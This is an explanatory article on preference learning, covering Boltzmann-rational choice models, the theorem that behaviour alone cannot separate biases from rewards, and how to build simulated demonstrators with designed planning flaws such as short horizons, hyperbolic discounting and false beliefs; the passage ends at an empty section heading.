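# Training preference learners on simulated demonstrators with designed flaws

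## Preferences, mistakes and the idea of simulated demonstrators

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do or choose. Recommendation feeds, route planners and chatbots depend on it, and most of the methods assume that people usually choose what they want.

The assumption fails in ordinary cases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If a learner (the program that infers preferences) assumes that people want what they frequently choose, it will predict this person's behavior very well, including that they will smoke tomorrow. But it will also wrongly rank smoking high among the things the person values. Checking its predictions would not reveal this error, because the predictions are correct.

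A person who smokes every day but says they want to quit may really prefer to smoke. Watching a real person for longer will not settle the question, but a simulated person's preference is known because someone specified it before the behaviour began.

### Reward, policy and planner

A small grid world used by Evans and colleagues illustrates the terms. An agent walks across a board of squares to find a place to eat, with doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop on the way. The agent is the demonstrator, whose behaviour the learner observes. The *state* is the square the agent stands on, plus anything else that matters, such as whether the noodle shop is open. An *action* is one step in some direction. The *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it, such as 2 for eating at the café, 1 for a doughnut and −0.1 for every step walked.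 A *policy* gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

The *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) place all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias in the planner.

Now the start square is two steps from a doughnut shop and six steps from the café, and the walk ends with the meal. An agent that plans every route to its end gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 from the café and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the doughnut, so it walks to the café. A second agent has the same reward function but plans only two steps ahead, too few to reach the café, so it eats the doughnut. Its choice is a *mistake*, which here means an action that is not the best available one under the demonstrator's own reward function and the true facts. A third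 agent plans perfectly but values doughnuts at 2 and the café at 1. It takes the same route as the second agent without making a mistake.

The two walks look identical to an observer. Observing more behaviour does not always help, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone never determines which part of it comes from the planner and which from the reward.

### Two kinds of data

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions taken in them. The largest published application is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned route preferences from the trips people made and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement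 Learning*, this used 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Each trip is a demonstration, but the data record a left turn in the same form whether the traveller preferred that route, turned out of habit or did not know about a shorter road.

A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from choices between options. Developers of language models use its scores to steer what the language model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data as triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For example, the prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a paid rater might choose between a brief, correct response and a long, confident, wrong one. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and some favor confident answers even when they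 are false. The triple doesn't record why the rater preferred a response.

### The noisy chooser

Nobody in the field believes that people choose perfectly. The standard allowance for error is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better options are chosen exponentially more often. If Q(a) is the total value of action a in the current state (the reward it brings at once plus the reward expected afterwards), the probability of that action is

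P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / [sum of exp(β · Q(b)) over all available actions b]

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the best action always wins. With only two options, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the rule shrinks to the *Bradley–Terry* form on which most reward models are trained:

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))]

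If the café has a utility of 2 and the doughnut a utility of 1, ignoring the walking, the demonstrator picks the café 52.5 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, which is barely above chance. This rises to 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent at β = 5.

The rule is popular partly because it applies so widely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, which may be explicit or implied. A full demonstration is a choice among possible behaviours, and pressing a robot's stop button is a choice among moments to stop. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often leave the coefficient β out of the formula, which sets it to 1 without a deliberate choice.

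In an older reading of the same formula, the noise contains no error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who estimate preferences from choices over time assume that the person chose the best option every time, for reasons the observer could not see. So even the random part of behaviour is not obviously a mistake, and someone has to decide whether to call it one.

### Errors that always go the same way

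Boltzmann noise makes choices vary around the best option, but it cannot make a person systematically choose a worse one. Suppose the smoker smokes on 350 days of the year and abstains on 15. The two-option rule reproduces this only if β times the reward gap between smoking and abstaining equals the natural logarithm of 350/15, which is about 3.15. Since β is never negative, the gap must be positive, which means the person is inferred to prefer smoking. Lowering β, which treats the person as more error-prone, only makes the gap larger (31.5 at β = 0.1), so the wish to quit is still not recovered.

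Under this rule, the lower-reward option in a two-way choice is chosen less than half the time. The probability that a person who prefers to abstain would smoke thirty days in a row is therefore below one in a billion. Any learner that models only this kind of error will reject the hypothesis that the person prefers to abstain.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show the same defect when the reward is known. In their example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. People repeat themselves because of bias, muscle memory or limited computing power, and Laidlaw and Dragan found environments in which the Boltzmann model predicted human behaviour no better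 than a random baseline. When the reward is unknown, a learner using this model attributes the repetition to the reward and infers that the person likes route A.

Collecting more data does not remove a consistent bias in preference labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that when raters compare chatbot responses, independent disturbances in their judgement tend to average out over many labels, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. They offer an argument and a plan for an audit and have not measured such a shift in any real dataset, but the statistical point doesn't depend on that measurement.

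Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the inferred preferences are correct either. Rawat and Rust give the limiting case, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not the person's true one.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Many preference learners use Bayesian inference. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the learner observes any behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given hypothesis is true. The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the observed behaviour.

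Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior of one half. Under the first, the café is worth 2 and the doughnut 1, and under the second, the values are reversed. The demonstrator then chooses the doughnut three times. At β = 1, each choice is 2.7 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the three together are about 20 times as likely, and the posterior for "prefers doughnuts" is 95 per cent. At β = 0.1, the same three choices give a posterior of only 57 per cent, because the demonstrator is assumed to be less reliable at getting what it wants.

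That assumption enters through the likelihood, which requires a planner to compute. If every hypothesis is a Boltzmann planner, none describes a café-lover who gives in whenever doughnuts are near. Evans and colleagues add such hypotheses, so that each one specifies an agent's beliefs, how it discounts the future and its noise, as well as its preferences. The three doughnuts may then fit the tempted café-lover and the doughnut-lover equally well, in which case the prior determines which is more probable.

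In an August 2026 survey of the field, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. Researchers also keep identifying new ways in which people depart from optimal choice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what is good for them, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The early choices are a poor guide to the viewer's taste, even though the viewer is not flawed.

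### Building the demonstrator

If the planner matters this much and nobody can observe it, one way forward is to simulate demonstrators whose planners are known. A researcher picks an environment, such as the restaurant grid, and draws a reward function at random. The researcher then picks a flaw type, meaning one designed departure from optimal planning such as short-sightedness or a false belief, and sets its strength. The researcher runs the resulting planner, records the walk, and stores it with the reward function and flaw that produced it. This process can be repeated thousands of times if necessary.

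The reward function and the true facts behind every walk are recorded, so a program can work out the best action in each state and mark every mistake. A learner trained on these records is given the behaviour along with the rewards and flaws that produced it. The hope is that it will learn how behaviour reflects rewards and flaws, and apply this to people whose rewards are unknown.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for not starting with real people. First, experimenters cannot assign a person a flaw, because people already have a mixture of flaws, some not yet discovered. Second, no one has access to a person's true reward function. Subjects could report their preferences, but the experimenter would need a theory of which biases distort the reports, and nothing in the experiment would reveal an error in that theory.

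Assigning people a reward function partly avoids the second obstacle, because the researchers then know the "true" reward. Ghosal and colleagues did this with seven volunteers in a grid world. They also made the controls slippery during demonstrations, so that good ones were hard to give. The slippery controls make errors more frequent but do not let researchers choose the kind of error. The method also depends on people really adopting the assigned goal, and it does not help with preferences they already have.

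Simulation also lets the experimenter control the strength of a demonstrator's bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) starts with Boltzmann-rational simulated demonstrators, strengthens a bias step by step, and tracks how the inferred reward changes. The researchers could not adjust the biases of real people, so with human data they held the human policy fixed and gradually moved the learner's assumed model from the Boltzmann ideal towards what the people actually did.

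A drawback of simulated demonstrators is that they have only the flaws their designers thought to include, so results obtained with them may not carry over to real people.

### Training data or test bench

Simulated demonstrators serve two purposes, and what a study can show depends on which one it uses them for. One is as a *test bench* for a learner designed by other means. The experimenter knows the true reward and scores the learner by how far its inferred reward is from the true one. Chan and colleagues simulate one flaw at a time, run exact Bayesian inference on the behaviour, and measure how much probability the inference assigns to the true reward. They found that treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy could give worse results than keeping the prior. Ghosal and colleagues also use simulated biases this way, to test whether fitting β to a demonstrator makes up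 for a bias the model leaves out. It helped with short-sightedness but not with over-optimism.

When the simulated population is used as *training data*, it shapes the learner itself. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018) trained a neural network on varied populations of grid-world agents. The network learned a prior about how agents act and applied it to new agents after a few observations. Its main task was predicting behaviour, however, and the smoker example shows that a model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong preference. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer the reward function by training a network to approximate the demonstrator's planner, with mixed results.

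Most published work uses simulated demonstrators as a test bench, measuring how much worse a learner does when the demonstrator has one flaw and the learner assumes another. We can only infer from these results how a learner trained on a particular mixture of flawed agents would interpret a real smoker's behavior.

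## Why behaviour alone cannot show what is a mistake

More data alone would not solve the problem of the smoker. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano grants the learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner then has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, and he thought that even this version was wide open.

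Christiano argues that a learner that perfectly matches a table of a person's behaviour will do exactly what the person does, even if that includes smoking. To do better than the person, it has to know which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that a crude error model is good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

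### Every behaviour fits every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised the problem. They too assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy π and everything about the environment, and they define a planner as any function from reward functions to policies. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p compatible with R.

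Let p be the planner that returns the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives. Since p(R) = π for every R, behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice, though this ambiguity is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious one that remains even when the planner is known. Adding a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it does not change behaviour. Varied environments help with this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences across the environments, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if it is not fully identified. When the planner is unknown, varied environments may not help, because a planner that ignores the reward can match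 the behaviour in every one of them.

Suppose a person smokes in the pub and abstains at home. Most of us would guess that the person wants to abstain but gives in when others are smoking. The table shows this reading, the three *degenerate pairs* that Armstrong and Mindermann construct from the policy itself, and the first reading with its signs reversed.

| Planner | Reward | Which actions are mistakes |
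|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action at home, smokes in the pub regardless | 1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | Smoking in the pub |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the alternative | None |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for the alternative | Both |
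| Takes the worst action at home, smokes in the pub regardless | −1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | Abstaining at home |

All five rows predict the same behaviour in both places, but they differ completely on what counts as a mistake. The first and last rows are opposites in this respect.

### What ignorance of the reward can cost

A helper that doesn't know the reward function might still look for a policy that is tolerable under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. The theorem concerns *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true reward function from the start.

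The proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mirror image of R is 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy can earn under R, and m the least. The policy's regret is then M − G under R and G − m under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them must be at least half that. If the evidence fits both reward functions equally well, the agent cannot tell which is the true one.

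Suppose a robot must either hide a smoker's cigarettes or fetch them, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Committing to either action could lose all the value, while tossing a coin loses half of it on average, whichever action is right. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, either of which might be the only valuable one. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable value.

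This worst-case result matters only while every reward function is still a serious candidate. A learner with good reason to think the mirror image a million times less likely could ignore it. Everitt and colleagues get positive results only after assuming that some states are free of distortion and that only a limited number of the others are distorted. The question is then what could justify treating the mirror image as so unlikely.

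### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Occam's razor does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and the degenerate pairs are very simple by that measure.

Applying p to R is a short operation that yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to as simple as a compatible pair can be. For the indifferent planner, the code ignores its input, runs the policy and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it gives a reward of 1 whenever an action matches the policy. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair adds about two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple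 as the original.

These steps depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every rival needs an enormously long one. Changing languages shifts complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their result for *c-reasonable* languages, in which the operations above add at most c to the length of a program. They argue that ordinary languages qualify because picking the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Pairs with "comparable" complexity can also differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another, and which pair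 is favoured depends on the language.

The weakest step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so the policy alone may not determine them. And after a very long search, nobody has found a simple way to separate biases from preferences.

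These arguments do not fully establish the conjecture, because a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if something like desires and biased planning really does produce it. Establishing the conjecture would require comparing the sensible pair with the shortest program for a human policy, and nobody knows what that program is. The objection is less of a problem for the sign reversal, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its negative would be only slightly longer.

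Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising computing time does not put the indifferent planner at a disadvantage, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one.

### The missing weights

Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of a policy under a given reward function as a sum over planners:

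P(π | R) = sum over all p of P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The first factor is easy to compute, since a given planner with a given reward either produces the policy or doesn't. The second, P(p), is how common the learner assumes each planner is. The sum is undefined without P(p), and the theorem shows that the learner cannot infer P(p) from behaviour.

A population of simulated demonstrators gives a learner information that behaviour alone does not, because the designer sets how common each flaw is. Suppose half the demonstrators want to abstain from smoking everywhere and half want to smoke everywhere. Independently of these wishes, 30 per cent give in to temptation in the pub, 10 per cent abstain at home out of habit, and the rest plan perfectly. The only demonstrators who smoke in the pub and abstain at home are then those who want to abstain but give in to temptation, and those who want to smoke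 but have the home habit. A learner that absorbed these shares would put the probability that such a person wants to abstain at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If the designer swapped the shares of the two flaws, the probability for the same behaviour would fall to 25 per cent.

The designer has also made a less obvious choice by leaving out people who want to smoke in the pub *and* abstain at home. For them, this behaviour would not involve a mistake, so adding them to the population would change the answer again.

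### Known rewards and shared planners

The theorem assumes that the learner knows none of the rewards. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) shows how much changes when the learner knows a few. In its example, a person bets on coin flips, and the observer assumes that they want more money however the coin lands. Before any flips, the person prefers a bet paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, they switch to the second bet, which pays less overall but more on tails. They apparently believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

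The observer can now use the mistake to infer a preference. After three heads, the same person prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Someone who expects tails is choosing four oranges over five apples, so they must like oranges more. Kőszegi and Rabin write that preferences can be "revealed by behavior, even when they are not implemented by behavior".

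This inference assumes that the person's taste for money doesn't depend on the coin and that the fallacy carries over from money to fruit. Without the first assumption, the choices could also be explained by the person enjoying betting on tails after three heads, as Kőszegi and Rabin concede. The second is needed because known rewards reveal only how the planner handles those rewards. A planner in the theorem can be any function, so it could handle fruit in any way.

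Assuming that the planner stays the same across tasks, without knowing any rewards, rules out much less. It can rule out the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, if a person with new goals behaves differently in the same surroundings. It cannot rule out the greedy planner, because each task can be assigned a reward for whatever the person does in it, and it cannot rule out the sign reversal either. Knowing one reward is usually enough to rule out the reversal, which is why Shah and colleagues designed one algorithm to use known rewards and another, for when no rewards are known, to assume that the person is near-optimal.

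Inferring that a behaviour is a mistake in one task because it is a mistake in another is also risky with real people. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. The experiments compared choices between gambles with choices in similar-looking tasks that involved no risk and had an objectively best answer. People appeared risk-averse in both, but the pattern faded sharply in the riskless tasks once subjects understood that no risk was involved. Much of the apparent match had come from confusion about the riskless tasks, so it is little evidence that caution about small gambles is also a mistake.

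### Asking people, or looking inside

The smoker could say that they want to quit, and people do seem able to spot some of their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had subjects state which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then gave them lottery choices that might break those rules. Many subjects whose choices conflicted with their rules revised the choices to fit.

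Formally, a person's statement about their preferences is also behaviour, and the planner that produced it is just as unknown. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares the problem to reading a dishonest politician's speech, where a learner can predict every word without taking any of it as true. It is reasonable to give statements priority over actions, but this is an assumption that can't be learned from the data. The results also depend on how people are asked. Bernheim and colleagues found that if low confidence is taken as the sign of a poor choice, the suspect choices are the ones without risk aversion, the opposite of what the comparison with riskless tasks implied. Low confidence often meant only that a gamble might turn out badly or that the options were nearly equal.

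Looking inside the person's head might help, as in a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and have strong cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and judge from his manner that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, she wants the money. This inference holds only if the part of the procedure labelled "estimate of winning" really is one. Programmers can guarantee that for a simulated Alice, but the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

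### A prior that is good enough

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as the paper calls them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

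They still expect that a few such assumptions and enough data might be sufficient. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) argues that a model of human mistakes may be good enough in practice as long as it is "not too misspecified", even if it never finds a person's exact preferences. This seems a sound reply to the theorem, which shows that some prior is necessary but not how accurate it must be. However, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model can produce disastrous decisions with high confidence.

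The main disagreement is over how few assumptions would be enough. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a handful of labelled examples of biases and preferences lets a learner make sense of everything people have written about their own minds. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for that. He argues that anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a price, is formally very close to a taste, and a learner that needs a new label for every such case has not learned the distinction. Anyone who builds a simulated population has to make the same distinction when deciding whether to attribute impatience to the planner or the reward, and who should make that decision is a separate dispute.

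## Writing a flaw into a simulated demonstrator

A designer who has decided that impatience belongs to the planner still has to write it as a procedure that a computer can run. The usual method is to take a planner with no flaws and change one piece of it. The flawless planner works out the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, by means of the *Bellman update*:

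V(s) ← max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In *value iteration*, the planner starts with all values at zero and repeats the update until the values stop changing. It then picks the action that gives the maximum in each state.

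### Changing one term at a time

Chan and colleagues built eight flawed planners by changing this formula. In the table, P, r and V stand for the terms above, and "rescaled" means divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one.

| Flaw | Change to the update | Limiting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maximum becomes an average of the actions' values, each value x weighted by exp(β · x) | β → ∞: the maximum. β = 0: the plain average, with random choice |
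| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled | n → ∞: the likeliest outcome seems certain. n → 0: all possible outcomes seem equally likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | P becomes P · exp(ω · (r + γV)), rescaled | ω → ∞: the best outcome seems certain. ω → −∞: the worst does |
| Loss aversion | A gain r becomes log(1 + r), and a loss of size r becomes −c · log(1 + r) | c → ∞: only losses matter. c → 0: only gains matter |
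| Peak-seeking | r + γV becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | α → 1: only the highest single reward on the path matters. α → 0: only the next reward does |
| Steep discounting | γ is lower than the true discount | γ → 0: only the next reward matters |
| Short horizon | The planner stops after h updates | h = 1: only the next reward matters. h → ∞: no flaw |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV becomes (r + V) / (1 + kV) | k → 0: no discounting |

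In the first row, the noise affects the values as well as the final choice. If a state offers two actions worth 10 and 0, a planner with β = 0.1 values the state at 7.3, because it expects to choose the worse action some of the time. It may therefore avoid a narrow path between two holes, even if a flawless planner would take that path.

Optimism and the illusion of control both distort probabilities, but only optimism depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a step on ice goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. With n = 2, the agent believes it will go where it aims 97 per cent of the time, and with n = 0.5 only 59 per cent, whatever lies to either side. If there is a hole worth −10 on the left and the other two outcomes are worth 0, an optimist with ω = 0.2 puts the chance of falling in at 1.5 per cent, and a pessimist with ω = −0.2 puts it at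 45 per cent. If a prize were there instead of a hole, the optimist would overestimate the chance of slipping to the left.

Neither distortion affects behaviour in a grid where every move succeeds, because both formulas leave a probability of 1 unchanged. A designer therefore has to choose an environment where the flaw can make a difference.

The loss-aversion formula also shrinks large rewards. This planner values ten separate rewards of 1 at 6.9 and a single reward of 10 at 2.4, though the true totals are equal. Chan and colleagues note that it behaves exactly like a flawless planner whose reward function includes the logarithms. Its loss aversion counts as a flaw only because the designer recorded the original rewards as the true ones.

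Peak-seeking is modelled on *duration neglect*, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. With α = 1, the planner chooses a path with rewards 0, 5 and 0 over one with rewards 4, 4 and 4. No value of α makes this planner flawless. No value of c makes the loss-averse planner flawless either, because the logarithms remain even at c = 1. An experiment that needs to increase a flaw gradually from zero cannot use either formula without changing it.

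### Three kinds of short-sightedness

The agents in the last three rows of the table all favour the near future, but they behave differently. Suppose a path has a reward of 3 one step ahead and a reward of 10 five steps ahead, and the walk ends when the agent takes either. The simplest hyperbolic agent multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay).

| Planner | Value of the 3 at the start | Value of the 10 at the start | Preferred at the start | Preferred one step later |
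|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.95 | 2.85 | 7.74 | 10 | 10 |
| Discount of 0.7 | 2.10 | 1.68 | 3 | 3 |
| Horizon of three steps | 3 | Out of sight | 3 | 3 |
| Weight of 1/(1 + delay) | 1.50 | 1.67 | 10 | 3 |

The second and third agents make the same choice here, but the second would switch to the larger reward if it were raised from 10 to 13, while the third would still take the 3 even if the larger reward were a million.

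The hyperbolic agent heads for the reward of 10 but switches to the reward of 3 when it gets there, because the smaller reward is now worth 3 to it and the larger one only 2. Evans and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with money. An agent with these weights chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, it switches and chooses the $100.

A short horizon can cause a reversal in the opposite direction. If the 3 is three steps away and the 10 is five, an agent with a three-step horizon sets out for the 3. Two steps later the 10 is within its horizon, and the agent walks past the 3 to get it. Among rules that weight rewards by delay alone, only exponential discounting, which weights a reward by γ to the power of its delay, never produces a reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential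 Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states this as a known result and treats the short horizon and hyperbolic discounting as two cases of the same inconsistency.

The hyperbolic update in the first table does not produce the reversal. It gives a single reward R that is T steps away a value of R / (1 + kRT), so larger rewards lose value faster. At k = 1, the reward of 10 is worth 0.20 at the start and the reward of 3 is worth 0.75, so the agent prefers the 3 from the beginning. This preference doesn't change as the agent gets closer, because the reciprocal of the value is 1/R + kT, and each step forward subtracts the same k from the reciprocals for both rewards, which keeps them in the same order.

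The original version of this update divides kV by the size of the expected reward, which restores the usual R / (1 + kT). Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, explain that without this factor the discount rate rises inappropriately with the reward. They also tested the corrected update on the choices of 25 people between money now and delayed payments, most of them in three instalments of $1,000. A model that discounted each instalment separately generally fitted the choices better than the corrected update did. The payments were hypothetical and the individual data noisy, but separate weights are still the better choice for a designer who wants reversals, because they produce reversals and generally fitted the choices better.

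### Naive and sophisticated planners

With separate weights, the designer also has to specify what the agent expects itself to do later. The agents of Evans and colleagues keep track of a delay d, the number of steps between now and the moment they are thinking about. With the notation adapted to the terms used so far, the expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s, d, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + the expected value of EU(s′, d + 1, a′)

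where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the agent expects to take there. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · EU(s, d, a)), and when it really acts, d is 0.

The two types differ only in how they predict a′:

- A *naive* agent predicts a′ with its choice rule at delay d + 1, as if its future self would weigh things as it does now.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ with its choice rule at delay 0, which is the rule it will really use.

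On the path with the 3 and the 10, with k = 1 and no noise, the naive agent imagines standing at the 3 and comparing 3/2 with 10/6, so it sets out for the 10, expecting to walk past the 3. When it arrives at the 3, the comparison is 3 against 2, and it stops. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so it takes another path if one reaches the 10 in five steps without passing the 3. If the detour needs six steps, the 10 is worth only 1.43 at the start, less than the 3's 1.5, and the agent goes for the 3 knowing that it will stop there.

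In the restaurant grid, Evans and colleagues call the naive agent Alice and the sophisticated one Beth. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop next to it and goes in. Another branch of the same shop is closer to her starting point, so her walk is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Beth takes a longer route that keeps her away from the doughnuts. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the designer can make doughnuts tempting by putting most of their reward first.

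Evans and colleagues write these agents as short programs in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. One function chooses an action, another computes expected utility, and each calls the other. Turning Alice into Beth requires changing one argument, the delay that the agent passes on when it simulates its next choice.

Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* agent, which keeps the preferences it had at the start. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. With rewards weighted by 1/(1 + delay), joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, which beats going home, worth 0. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is now better. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the naive agent joins and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never joins.

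All three have the same reward function and discount curve, and it is not obvious which of them makes a mistake. Going home after joining is wrong by the agent's initial preferences and by the undiscounted total of 13 for the full plan, but right by the agent's preferences at that moment. Skalse and Abate point out that "better policy" no longer has a single meaning once preferences change over time. A designer who wants to label mistakes in the training data has to choose one of these standards, since the simulation doesn't determine which to use.

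### False beliefs

An agent can also plan well from wrong information. Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability p(s) for each possible state of the world, such as the noodle shop being open or closed. When the agent makes an observation o, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

It then computes expected utility as before, but averages over the states it considers possible:

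EU(a) = the average over s, weighted by p(s | o), of [r(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + the expected EU of the next step]

The next step starts from the updated belief, and the agent can again predict its later choice naively or with sophistication.

Suppose the noodle shop is closed, but the agent thinks it is open with probability 0.9. The agent values noodles at 3 and the café at 2. Ignoring distance, the expected value of going to the noodle shop is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the agent goes there first. When it sees the closed door, its belief that the shop is open drops to almost zero, and it goes to the café instead. This agent's only flaw is its starting belief. Its detour can look just like Beth's, and the learner has to tell the two apart.

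A false belief of this kind disappears when the agent sees the evidence, but the agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* keep theirs no matter how their moves turn out. They move through a grid where every move has some chance of sending them sideways. The overconfident agent plans as if the most likely result of each move were more likely than it is, and the underconfident agent plans as if it were less likely. As a result, the overconfident agent takes the shortest path along the edge of a penalty area, while the underconfident agent makes a long loop around it.

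People tend to judge an event more probable if it is recent or easy to recall. A grid has no obvious equivalent of a vivid memory, so these two agents use a simpler, fixed distortion. The paper also includes a noisy version of each agent, which computes the flawed values first and then applies Boltzmann choice to them.

### Planners that search or notice too little

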